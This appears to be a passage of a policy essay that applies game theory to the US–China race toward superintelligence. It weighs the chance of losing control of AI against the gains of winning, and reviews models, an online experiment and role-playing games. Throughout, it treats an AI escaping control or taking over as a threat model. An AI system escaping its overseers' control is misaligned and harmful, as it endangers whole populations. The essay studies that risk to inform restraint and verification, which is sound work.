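The risk of losing control of AI gives states a new way to endanger each other by accident. The British navy threatened German trade whether or not Britain intended it to, but someone in London still had to order a blockade. An AI system that has escaped control could do harm without anyone ordering it to. Khrushchev could reassure Kennedy by telling him that the Soviet Union had no sensible reason to attack. A Chinese or American leader who sincerely gave a similar assurance about superintelligence would address L but leave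 qH unchanged.

Nuclear weapons once seemed to pose a danger of this kind. According to the essay, some people working on the atomic bomb feared it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated before the first test that the probability was small, but nobody has a comparable calculation for q. If ignition had been likely, not building the bomb would have been a stag hunt too.

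### When a mutual race is riskier than a lone one

The essay uses the same q whether one side races or both do. This is convenient but hard to believe, because a state in a close race has more reason to skip tests than one that knows its rival has stopped and can take time over safety.

Two economic models of competing companies support this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed and raises the chance of doom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the number of labs doesn't itself change the industry's total hazard at a given level of research.

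In Gan's illustrative figures, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three labs race and 4.1% when they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating it. The 4.1% applies to labs slowing down together, not to one lab racing after the others have stopped. The models are evidence that a mutual race is riskier, but weaker evidence of how much riskier.

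Suppose there are two risks. The lone risk applies when only one state races, so it affects both DC and CD. The mutual risk applies when both race, so it affects only DD. If G and L are 1 and H is 9, CD is −1 minus 8 times the lone risk, and DD is −9 times the mutual risk.

If the lone risk is 5%, CD is −1.40, and mutual racing is worse than that when the mutual risk exceeds about 15.6%. A state would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, but it would rather give way than have both sides race, so the game is Chicken. If the lone risk is 12%, CD is −1.96, and mutual racing becomes the worst outcome when the mutual risk exceeds about 21.8%. The game is then Harmony, because a state no longer prefers racing alone to mutual restraint.

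| Lone risk | Mutual risk | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −1.40 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 0.50 | −1.80 | −1.40 | Chicken |
| 12% | 18% | 0 | −0.20 | −1.62 | −1.96 | Stag hunt |
| 12% | 25% | 0 | −0.20 | −2.25 | −1.96 | Harmony |

In both cases the mutual race has to be about ten percentage points riskier before a state would rather stay out, because joining replaces a certain defeat with an even chance of victory. This threshold depends heavily on L. If L is 5 instead of 1 and the lone risk is 5%, the mutual risk has to exceed about 46%. At a mutual risk of 20%, the game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas with L at 1 it was Chicken. A larger L can also turn Harmony back into a stag hunt, but it can't turn a stag hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, because L doesn't affect the choice between racing alone and mutual restraint.

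In Chicken, mutual restraint is still not an equilibrium, because each side would break it to race alone, even though both governments now agree that a mutual race is the worst outcome. The tactics Jervis lists for making the other side give way are poorly suited to AI. A government can commit itself in advance by spending heavily on data centres and promising voters victory. It can interfere with the channels the other side might use to warn it. It can also pretend not to understand the situation, which here would mean dismissing the danger of losing control, perhaps until its own officials believed the pretence.

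If both sides commit to racing, they get the mutual race that neither wanted. Even without commitments, they may fail to settle who gives way. Chicken has a third equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between racing and holding back. If the risk of losing control is 5% when one side races alone and 20% when both race, each side races about 56% of the time, so both race about 31% of the time.

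A government has these preferences if it trusts its own programme when no rival is pressing it and fears only a reckless contest. Aschenbrenner's proposal that a coalition of democracies should build a lead and use part of it to work on safety depends on something like this belief, and also on China giving way. Warnings about the dangers of racing could therefore push two rivals into Chicken if each applied them only to a close race. Restraint is stable only if both rivals believe that a state racing alone would also be in danger.

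### If the first system does not settle everything

In the essay's original model, Harmony occurs only when losing control is certain. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author agrees that Harmony could cover a whole range of risks if the loser of the race also went on to build a superintelligence that could escape control. A forum post titled *Claim* analyzes a game much like the essay's in which each side runs a separate risk of catastrophe.

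If the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)², which is 19% when q is 10%. With G and L at 1 and H at 9, racing alone stops being better than mutual restraint when q reaches 10%, and mutual racing becomes worse than restraining alone when q passes about 11.1%. As q rises, the game therefore changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt at 10% and to Harmony at about 11.1%, and it is never Chicken.

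The two systems' failures may not be independent. Laboratories that use similar methods might well make the same mistake, in which case the second system would add less risk than if it failed independently of the first.

A less decisive first system also reduces the winner's gain, G, which lowers the threshold. If G is 0.5 and H is still 9, racing alone stops being worthwhile at about 5.3%. But a world with several powerful systems might also be better at containing one that escaped. If that reduced H from 9 to 4 while G stayed at 1, the threshold would rise to 20%. The essay rules this out by assuming that a controlled AI built later has no chance against an uncontrolled one built first. Without that assumption, a less decisive first system could encourage or discourage restraint, depending mainly on whether such a defence would work.

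### If the harm falls unequally

Extinction would be equally bad for both sides, but what Stix and colleagues call a "bounded" loss of control might harm one side more than the other. Most of the damage could fall on the networks and factories of the country that built the system, or it could spread to countries less able to cope.

A state's threshold includes only the harm that state would suffer. Suppose an accident does a harm of 9 to the builder and 3 to its rival. Racing alone still stops being worthwhile at a risk of 10%. But the harm no longer cancels out when the rival races, because a state that joins in might cause the accident itself and suffer 9 instead of 3. Above a risk of 25%, it would rather let the rival race alone, and the game becomes Harmony.

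If the numbers are reversed, so that the builder suffers 3 and its rival 9, the threshold for racing alone rises to 25%, and a state whose rival is racing has even more reason to join. At a risk of 15%, two states that would be in a stag hunt if they shared the harm equally are instead in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The risk therefore deters a government much less if it thinks it could keep the worst of an accident out of its own country, even if the total damage to the world is the same.

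### If restraint has costs of its own

The model sets the payoff for mutual restraint at zero, as if the world would stay as it is. There are two reasons to expect a lower payoff.

Danger would remain even under a pause or an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms and assumes that systems which have already outrun safety research stay dangerous during a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, favours an agreement called Plan A, under which each country would regulate its own companies in a way the others could verify. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, though he thinks every alternative is worse.

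With a 15% risk under restraint and no benefits from it, CC falls from 0 to −1.35. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint only if its risk exceeds 23.5%. This requires racing to add 8.5 points of risk, slightly less than the original 10. A danger that is present whatever the states do gives neither of them a reason to race. Plan A would also eventually produce powerful AI, and if each side could expect half of what a winner gains, the threshold would drop to about 19%.

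The added risk could be large. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort on safety. These are one researcher's judgments, and the gap reflects how much people care about safety as well as how fast they develop AI.

Each state also loses whatever AI would have provided during the delay. If that loss is 0.5, half of what winning is worth, the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. Plan A's supporters think the loss would be smaller, because even AI frozen at today's capabilities would transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. But leaders might weigh the delay differently than states would. One reader of the essay pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could let a leader live more or less indefinitely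 instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension yet, though the heads of AI companies might be.

The model also leaves out the risk that racing provokes a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three dangers for the United States: losing the race, provoking a conflict that might turn nuclear, and losing control of AI. If a state that raced alone had reason to expect an attack before it finished, DC would fall and restraint would become easier. For example, if the expected damage from such a conflict lowered DC by 0.3, the threshold would fall from 10% to 7%.

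### If winning is worth as much as losing control costs

The threshold is most sensitive to the ratio of G to H, and one objection to the essay concerns this ratio. The same reader noted that a catastrophe kills everyone alive, but a victory might let the winner use all the resources within reach, far beyond Earth, for whatever it values. On that scale, G could equal or exceed H. Racing alone would then be worthwhile at any risk up to 50% if G equaled H, or up to 67% if G were twice H.

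The reader didn't think real leaders reason like this, and it would be odd for a government to accept an even chance of killing its whole population to reach the stars. But a milder version is plausible. A leader who expects superintelligence to end disease, poverty and every military threat might think that losing control is only two or three times as bad as winning is good, which puts the threshold between 25% and 33%.

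The reader also suggested that a victorious rival probably wouldn't destroy the losing side, and might share many of its values. If so, L is lower. This doesn't change the threshold, but it can make both states prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint when the risk is very small. With L at 0.5, G at 1 and H at 9, they do so below a risk of about 2.7%.

The essay argues that most of the people building these systems already take the danger seriously enough for cooperation to be possible. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more. At a ratio of nine, 10% is the break-even point, so a small shift in either judgment would change the answer. An overall estimate of the danger from AI is also the wrong number for this comparison if it assumes that the present race continues, because the top two payoffs depend on the risk a state would face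 if it raced after its rival had stopped. That risk could be considerably lower.

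## What have models and experiments on the AI race found?

Nobody has measured how much racing adds to the danger, so researchers have mostly studied the AI race with mathematical models, and more recently with experiments and role-playing games. The modellers disagree about whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a stag hunt, mostly because they differ in how they compare a catastrophe with victory and defeat, and in how they define restraint.

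### Early models of companies and teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build powerful AI, each choosing how much safety to give up for speed. A team's choice depends on how capable the teams are, how much it would mind a rival's victory, and what the teams know about each other. The model is a standard reference for the "race to the bottom", in which a team that cuts corners lowers its rivals' chances of winning and so gives them a reason to cut corners too.

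In this model, a catastrophe is no worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy, a limit that Roussel and colleagues later removed. The limit favours racing. If losing control were only as bad as losing the race, and losing the race were as bad as winning is good, a state following the G/(G + H) rule would race alone at any risk below 50%. The model can show how a race becomes dangerous, but it gives the racers little reason to decide that the prize isn't worth the danger.

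In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, listed five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. By cooperation they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while remaining free to compete in everything else. The factors are confidence that the others will cooperate, and the same changes in the four payoffs that Jervis listed for states. They also noted that trust backfires in games like Chicken, because a player who is sure the other will give way has less reason to give way itself, which fits Jervis's warning about such games.

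Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. A government can put the same pressure on its own AI companies, but nobody can put it on the governments of the United States and China. Jervis's account of the security dilemma starts from this lack of authority above states.

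### Whether a decisive advantage implies a dangerous race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that the race between states is a stag hunt, which they called a trust dilemma. They agreed with Aschenbrenner and others who favour racing that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. But they argued that anyone who accepts both premises should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

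A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects, or see the danger coming and interfere. But a sudden leap would also make losing control more likely, because methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on much stronger ones, and researchers would have little time to find new methods. Losing control would also be worse, because a system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat the army of the state that built it.

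Katzke and Futerman saw two more dangers for a state that races. The first is war, because rivals that can't steal the technology have more reason to attack the data centres. If they can steal it, they can keep pace, and the lead is worth little. The second is that a few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in the country and end democracy. Both dangers lower what a state can expect from racing alone (DC).

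The argument gives the direction in which the risk should change but not the size of the change. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely loss of control is, and a larger military advantage also makes victory worth more to a state that wants to dominate. Their conclusion depends heavily on the premise that states want only to survive. Such a state gains almost nothing by overpowering a rival that has already stopped, so G is close to zero, and even a small risk makes racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A state that Glaser would call greedy has a larger G, so racing alone is worse than mutual restraint only if the risk is high enough to outweigh that gain.

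The payoff table they printed doesn't quite show the game they described:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's table is a stag hunt only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column. A state then gets 10 from mutual cooperation, 2 from exploiting its rival, 1 from mutual defection and 0 from being exploited. They must have meant this, because in their text each state defects if the other does. By convention, however, the first number belongs to the player who chooses the row. A state would then get 2 if it cooperates alone and 0 if it exploits its rival, so it should cooperate whatever the rival does, and the game is Harmony.

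Katzke and Futerman also gave an example in which a state races even though it fears extinction. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it regards as equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because building halves the chance of the worst outcome. The physicist Arthur Compton thought accepting Nazi rule was better than risking the end of humanity with the first atomic test, but they didn't expect governments to reason like that.

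The example is still compatible with a stag hunt. The United States here does not want to win, but builds because it doubts that China will hold back. It would hold back itself if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

### A model in which catastrophe can be worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues made the comparison numerical. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and the result depends on five quantities:

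- **The capability gap** is how far the stronger state (the frontrunner) leads the weaker one (the laggard).
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of catastrophe, K,** is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.
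- **The safety level** is perfect for a state that pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −K for a catastrophe. Only the winner's choice affects the danger, so if a state pauses and still wins, nobody loses control.

Roussel and colleagues took the 15% from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters such as human extinction. The model assumes that a pause by states would remove all of this danger, but the researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general and weren't asked how much a pause would reduce it.

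A contest function turns capability into a chance of winning. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)), where gap is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty. With no gap, the probability is 50%. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^b, where b is the risk it accepts divided by σ. If the risk is 15% and σ is 0.1, b is 1.5, which raises even odds to about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance of winning.

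Two thresholds follow from this. Here, r is the risk of racing, and P is a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

- If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when K is at least W(1 − e^(−b))(1 − P)/r − 1.
- If its rival races, a state still does better to pause when K is at least (1 − r)W(e^b − 1)(1 − P)/r − 1.

For equal rivals with a full winner's advantage (W = 1), a 15% risk and an uncertainty of 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

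| Cost of catastrophe (K) | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, both states race. In Trust, both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. A fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. In it, that state pauses and the other races to overtake it.

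The race is therefore a stag hunt only when a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. This range changes when the other quantities do.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Stag hunt | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | K below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | K below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | K below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

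With a winner's advantage of 0.7, the loser of a safe race still gets 0.3, so both states have less reason to cut corners. Doubling the uncertainty has a stronger effect, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of gaining from it: its chance of beating a rival that pauses falls from 82% to 68%. The stag hunt then covers a much narrower range, mostly because the upper part of its former range becomes Harmony. Two states that each thought a catastrophe three times as bad as a win is good would need to trust each other in order to pause at an uncertainty of 0.1, but at 0.2 each would pause whatever it expected the other to do.

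### Two assumptions that make pausing easier

One of the two states in this model still builds superintelligence and wins, so "pausing" here isn't a moratorium in the usual sense. A state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. A large enough K can therefore make pausing worthwhile even when the rival races.

Suppose instead that pausing means building nothing, so that a state racing alone is sure to win, and that each state values the present situation halfway between winning and losing. With a 15% risk, racing alone stops being worthwhile when K passes about 2.3, compared with 1.6. The upper threshold disappears, because a state whose rival is racing always does better to race too, as in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. There is therefore no Safe Harmony, and above the 2.3 threshold the game is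 a stag hunt however bad the catastrophe is.

The model also assumes that a state which takes a smaller risk gains less speed, since b depends on the risk. For equal rivals, cutting the risk of racing from 15% to 1% raises the lower threshold only from 1.6 to 3.8, because a state that accepts a 1% risk barely improves its odds. If pausing means building nothing, the same cut raises the threshold from 2.3 to 49.

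Linking risk to speed is reasonable when states are choosing how many safety tests to skip. It makes much less sense if the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, because a state could then gain the whole prize at a risk it believed was small. A government that trusts its engineers would pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, but might well break a real moratorium.

### Being ahead or behind

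The same formulas also show what happens when one rival has a lead. The next table gives the values of K that produce each result, with the risk held at 15%, the winner's advantage at 1 and the uncertainty at 0.1.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Stag hunt | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
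| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A moderate lead makes it harder to reach an agreement, because the laggard has more reason to break it. If both pause, a frontrunner with a 73% chance of winning leaves the laggard with 27%, which the laggard can raise to 62% by racing alone. Even if the laggard is certain the frontrunner has stopped, it won't stop until K reaches 2.8.

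With a larger lead, the frontrunner no longer needs the laggard's cooperation. A frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning still wins 62% of the time, and safely, if it pauses while the laggard races. Once K passes 1.4, it prefers pausing at those odds to racing and adding to the danger. When the frontrunner's chance is above about 79%, the stag hunt disappears, because at no value of K does each state need assurance from the other before it will pause.

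Roussel and colleagues wrote that Preemption is dominant when the states are nearly equal. Their formulas only partly support this. Near parity, mutual racing can persist at a much higher level of harm from catastrophe, up to 8.9, but mutual restraint also becomes possible at a lower level than it does with a moderate lead. Two equal states therefore have more to gain from reassuring each other than that claim suggests.

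Close races are dangerous in other models too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a frontrunner takes more risks when it has a close competitor. Askell and colleagues argued that close competitors have more to gain by not returning each other's cooperation, which makes each less confident that the other will cooperate. They pointed to OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Such a pledge removes the close competitor, but it's hard to imagine the United States or China making one to the other.

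*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety for performance while developing a military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. It found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes a large difference to the chance of victory. This fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, where lower uncertainty (σ) also makes a small lead count for more.

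Learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had also found that knowing too much about a rival's progress could make a race more dangerous. A government that publishes its progress to reassure a rival might therefore frighten it by revealing that the race is close.

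*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a capable laggard in a very hostile rivalry may cut corners to gamble for an advantage. Hostility has much the same effect here as the winner's advantage in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because the more a state would mind losing, the more it will risk to avoid it.

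### Why RAND called it a Prisoner's Dilemma

The title of a RAND Corporation report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), seems to contradict the idea that the race is a stag hunt. The report models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI (AI that can do most of the thinking people do) at a baseline speed or faster, with less attention to risk. They choose once, at the same time, and with the same information. The model assumes that exactly one country will get AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is also positive because the technology eventually spreads.

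Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that both countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of going faster. If the perceived risks are larger, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. This second case closely resembles a stag hunt. They concluded that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries create ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger.

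So the disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is mostly about which payoffs are realistic. Their model also puts equal rivals in a Prisoner's Dilemma if a catastrophe is only as bad as a win is good. Root (2026), another RAND researcher, reached a compatible conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He added cumulative existential risks to a model of the race and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

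The models also differ in what they allow states to do.

| Model | What restraint means | How bad a catastrophe can be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Taking more care while still competing | No worse than losing to the worst enemy | Competition makes teams cut corners |
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | As bad as total defeat | Stag hunt, for states that want only to survive |
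| Roussel and colleagues | Building slowly and safely, with one state still winning | Any number of times worse than a win is good | Depends on the cost of catastrophe, the gap, the winner's advantage and uncertainty |
| Abraham and colleagues | Building at baseline speed, with one country still first | Can exceed the advantage of being first | Acceleration if the advantage is larger, more stable cooperation if the costs are |

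Katzke and Futerman found a stag hunt even though they treated catastrophe as no worse than defeat, because the result depends on whether catastrophe outweighs the gain from racing against a rival that has stopped. That gain is small if the state wants only to survive and the rival really has stopped building. It can be large if both states will finish the race anyway and are competing only to finish first.

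In the RAND model, both countries keep trying to win even under an agreement to go at baseline speed, so the fear of losing remains. The report is good evidence that a speed limit would be hard to keep when being first matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence about a ban, because it doesn't include an outcome in which nobody gets AGI.

### An experimental race

These models assume that players work out what is best for them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do by having pairs play for money as companies in a technology race.

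The experiment grew out of a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues presented in *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers in the model choose at each step to be safe or unsafe. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their winnings. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large and close. Everyone is then better off being safe if the risk of a setback is above 33%, but the safe strategy tends to spread only if the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues called the range between those figures the dilemma zone.

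If only the final prize counts, the dilemma zone contains both a Prisoner's Dilemma and a stag hunt. When the risk is between 33% and 67%, a developer whose rival is safe still does better by being unsafe, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 67%, the game is a stag hunt, because the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe too. But until the risk reaches 78%, a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will still choose to be unsafe. In this model, then, turning a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt isn't enough to make developers cooperate.

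Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people recruited online. In each round of a two-player race, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

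Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table gives the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, with Safe labeled C and Unsafe labeled D.

| Maximum risk | CC | DC | DD | CD | Game |
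|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

If the other players always choose Safe, the best reply is to always choose Safe too when the maximum risk is above about 52%. If they always choose Unsafe, the best reply is to always choose Unsafe as long as the maximum risk is no higher than about 92%.

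From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they didn't. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict who chose Unsafe.

At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect almost nine times as many points as two who always chose Unsafe. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that even severe danger may not produce restraint by itself.

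The evidence that the 10% group differed from the others is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups, and it had a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group. In a simple comparison, people in the 10% group chose Unsafe significantly more often, but the difference was no longer significant in regressions that accounted for age, sex, nationality, attitudes to risk and playing in pairs.

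The rival's previous choice seemed to matter more than the size of the risk. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round by about 2.4. This looks like the distrust that keeps hunters in a stag hunt chasing rabbits. But another regression allowed each pair to have its own general tendency to be unsafe. In that regression, the estimated effect of a rival's Unsafe choice on participants who had just chosen Safe was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both people were inclined to be unsafe from the start.

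The evidence that falling behind makes people act unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

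The stag hunts in the table depend on players who never change their choice. A player who can change it can exploit a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds. That player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice brings only a 10% risk of a setback. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, always choosing Safe was no longer an equilibrium in any of the three groups. An AI agreement would face the same problem if a small breach could decide who wins.

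The experiment's race also differs in an important way from one in which everyone fears losing control of AI. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player whose rival was unsafe could do well by deliberately staying half a step behind, where a setback couldn't harm them. A state that stays behind in an AI race is still in danger if its rival loses control. The experiment shows how people respond to competitive pressure and private danger, but a test of shared danger would need a setback that wiped out both players' earnings.

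### What happened in simulation games

Role-playing games allow more realistic choices than a two-button experiment, but with much less experimental control. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the governments of the United States and China and large technology companies from both countries. They decide what research to fund and what policies to adopt, and can keep some actions secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators observed in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

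Races in the games often ended in conflict. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing, usually after the players had split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Katzke and Futerman cited these games when they argued that racing could provoke a war, so their argument and the games aren't independent evidence of that risk.

The players rarely gave up a chance to win because of the danger. In almost all the games, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy transformative AI the choice to delay, and no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. Several teams often finished in the same turn, and each then had to roll dice to find out whether its system was safe. The story ended badly if any of them failed, so every extra racer added to the danger, which should have given a team more reason to stay out.

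These players knew more about AI risk than most people do. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so their choices are hard to attribute to ignorance. But the rules gave each team conditions for victory, the game ended soon after deployment, and nobody had to live in the resulting world. Players could therefore take risks much more easily than a president whose decisions affect real people.

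The facilitators also had a lot of influence over what happened. They designed the game, decided on the spot whether many of the players' actions succeeded, and later wrote the paper from memory, helped by written records of 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledged that these roles could bias the stories. The games are useful for finding ways a race could go wrong, but how often an outcome occurs in them is poor evidence of how likely it is in the real world.

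In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in private whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be, which depended on how much effort the teams had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources cheated.

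## If the race is a stag hunt, how much trust does restraint need?

The teams that cheated in *Intelligence Rising* may have been willing to keep an agreement but unsure that the others would. States in a stag hunt have the same problem, because mutual racing is an equilibrium alongside mutual restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* therefore concludes that "the hard part is verification and assurance". How much assurance a state needs depends on the same four payoffs.

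### The trust threshold

Suppose a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability p. It can expect p × CC + (1 − p) × CD if it restrains, and p × DC + (1 − p) × DD if it races. Restraint is the better choice when p is above the trust threshold:

(DD − CD) / [(CC − DC) + (DD − CD)]

DD − CD is what a state loses through misplaced trust, by restraining itself when its rival races. CC − DC is what it loses through misplaced suspicion, by racing when its rival holds back. Trust here means only the probability a state assigns to its rival's restraint. A government can detest its rival and still be 90% sure that the rival will hold back, perhaps because it thinks the rival fears the technology.

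With the worked example's payoffs and G = L = 1, a side loses 1 − q from misplaced trust and qH − (1 − q) from misplaced suspicion. These losses add up to qH, so the threshold is (1 − q)/(qH). The table shows the threshold when H is 9.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Cost of misplaced trust | Cost of misplaced suspicion | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.20 | 81% |
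| 15% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 18.2% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 2.00 | 26% |

Below a risk of 10%, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough to justify restraint. Between 10% and about 18%, it is a stag hunt in which racing is the safer bet, because a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival will probably do the same. Above about 18%, restraint is the safer bet. At 30%, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

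For other values of H, restraint becomes the safer bet when the risk reaches 2/(2 + H). This threshold is 9.5% if losing control is 19 times as bad as winning is good, and 40% if it is three times as bad.

The fear of defeat didn't affect where the Prisoner's Dilemma ends, but it greatly raises the trust threshold. If L is 5 instead of 1, the threshold at a 15% risk rises from 63% to 84%, and restraint becomes the safer bet only once the risk exceeds about 31%. Anything that made defeat less terrible, such as better defences, would lower the threshold.

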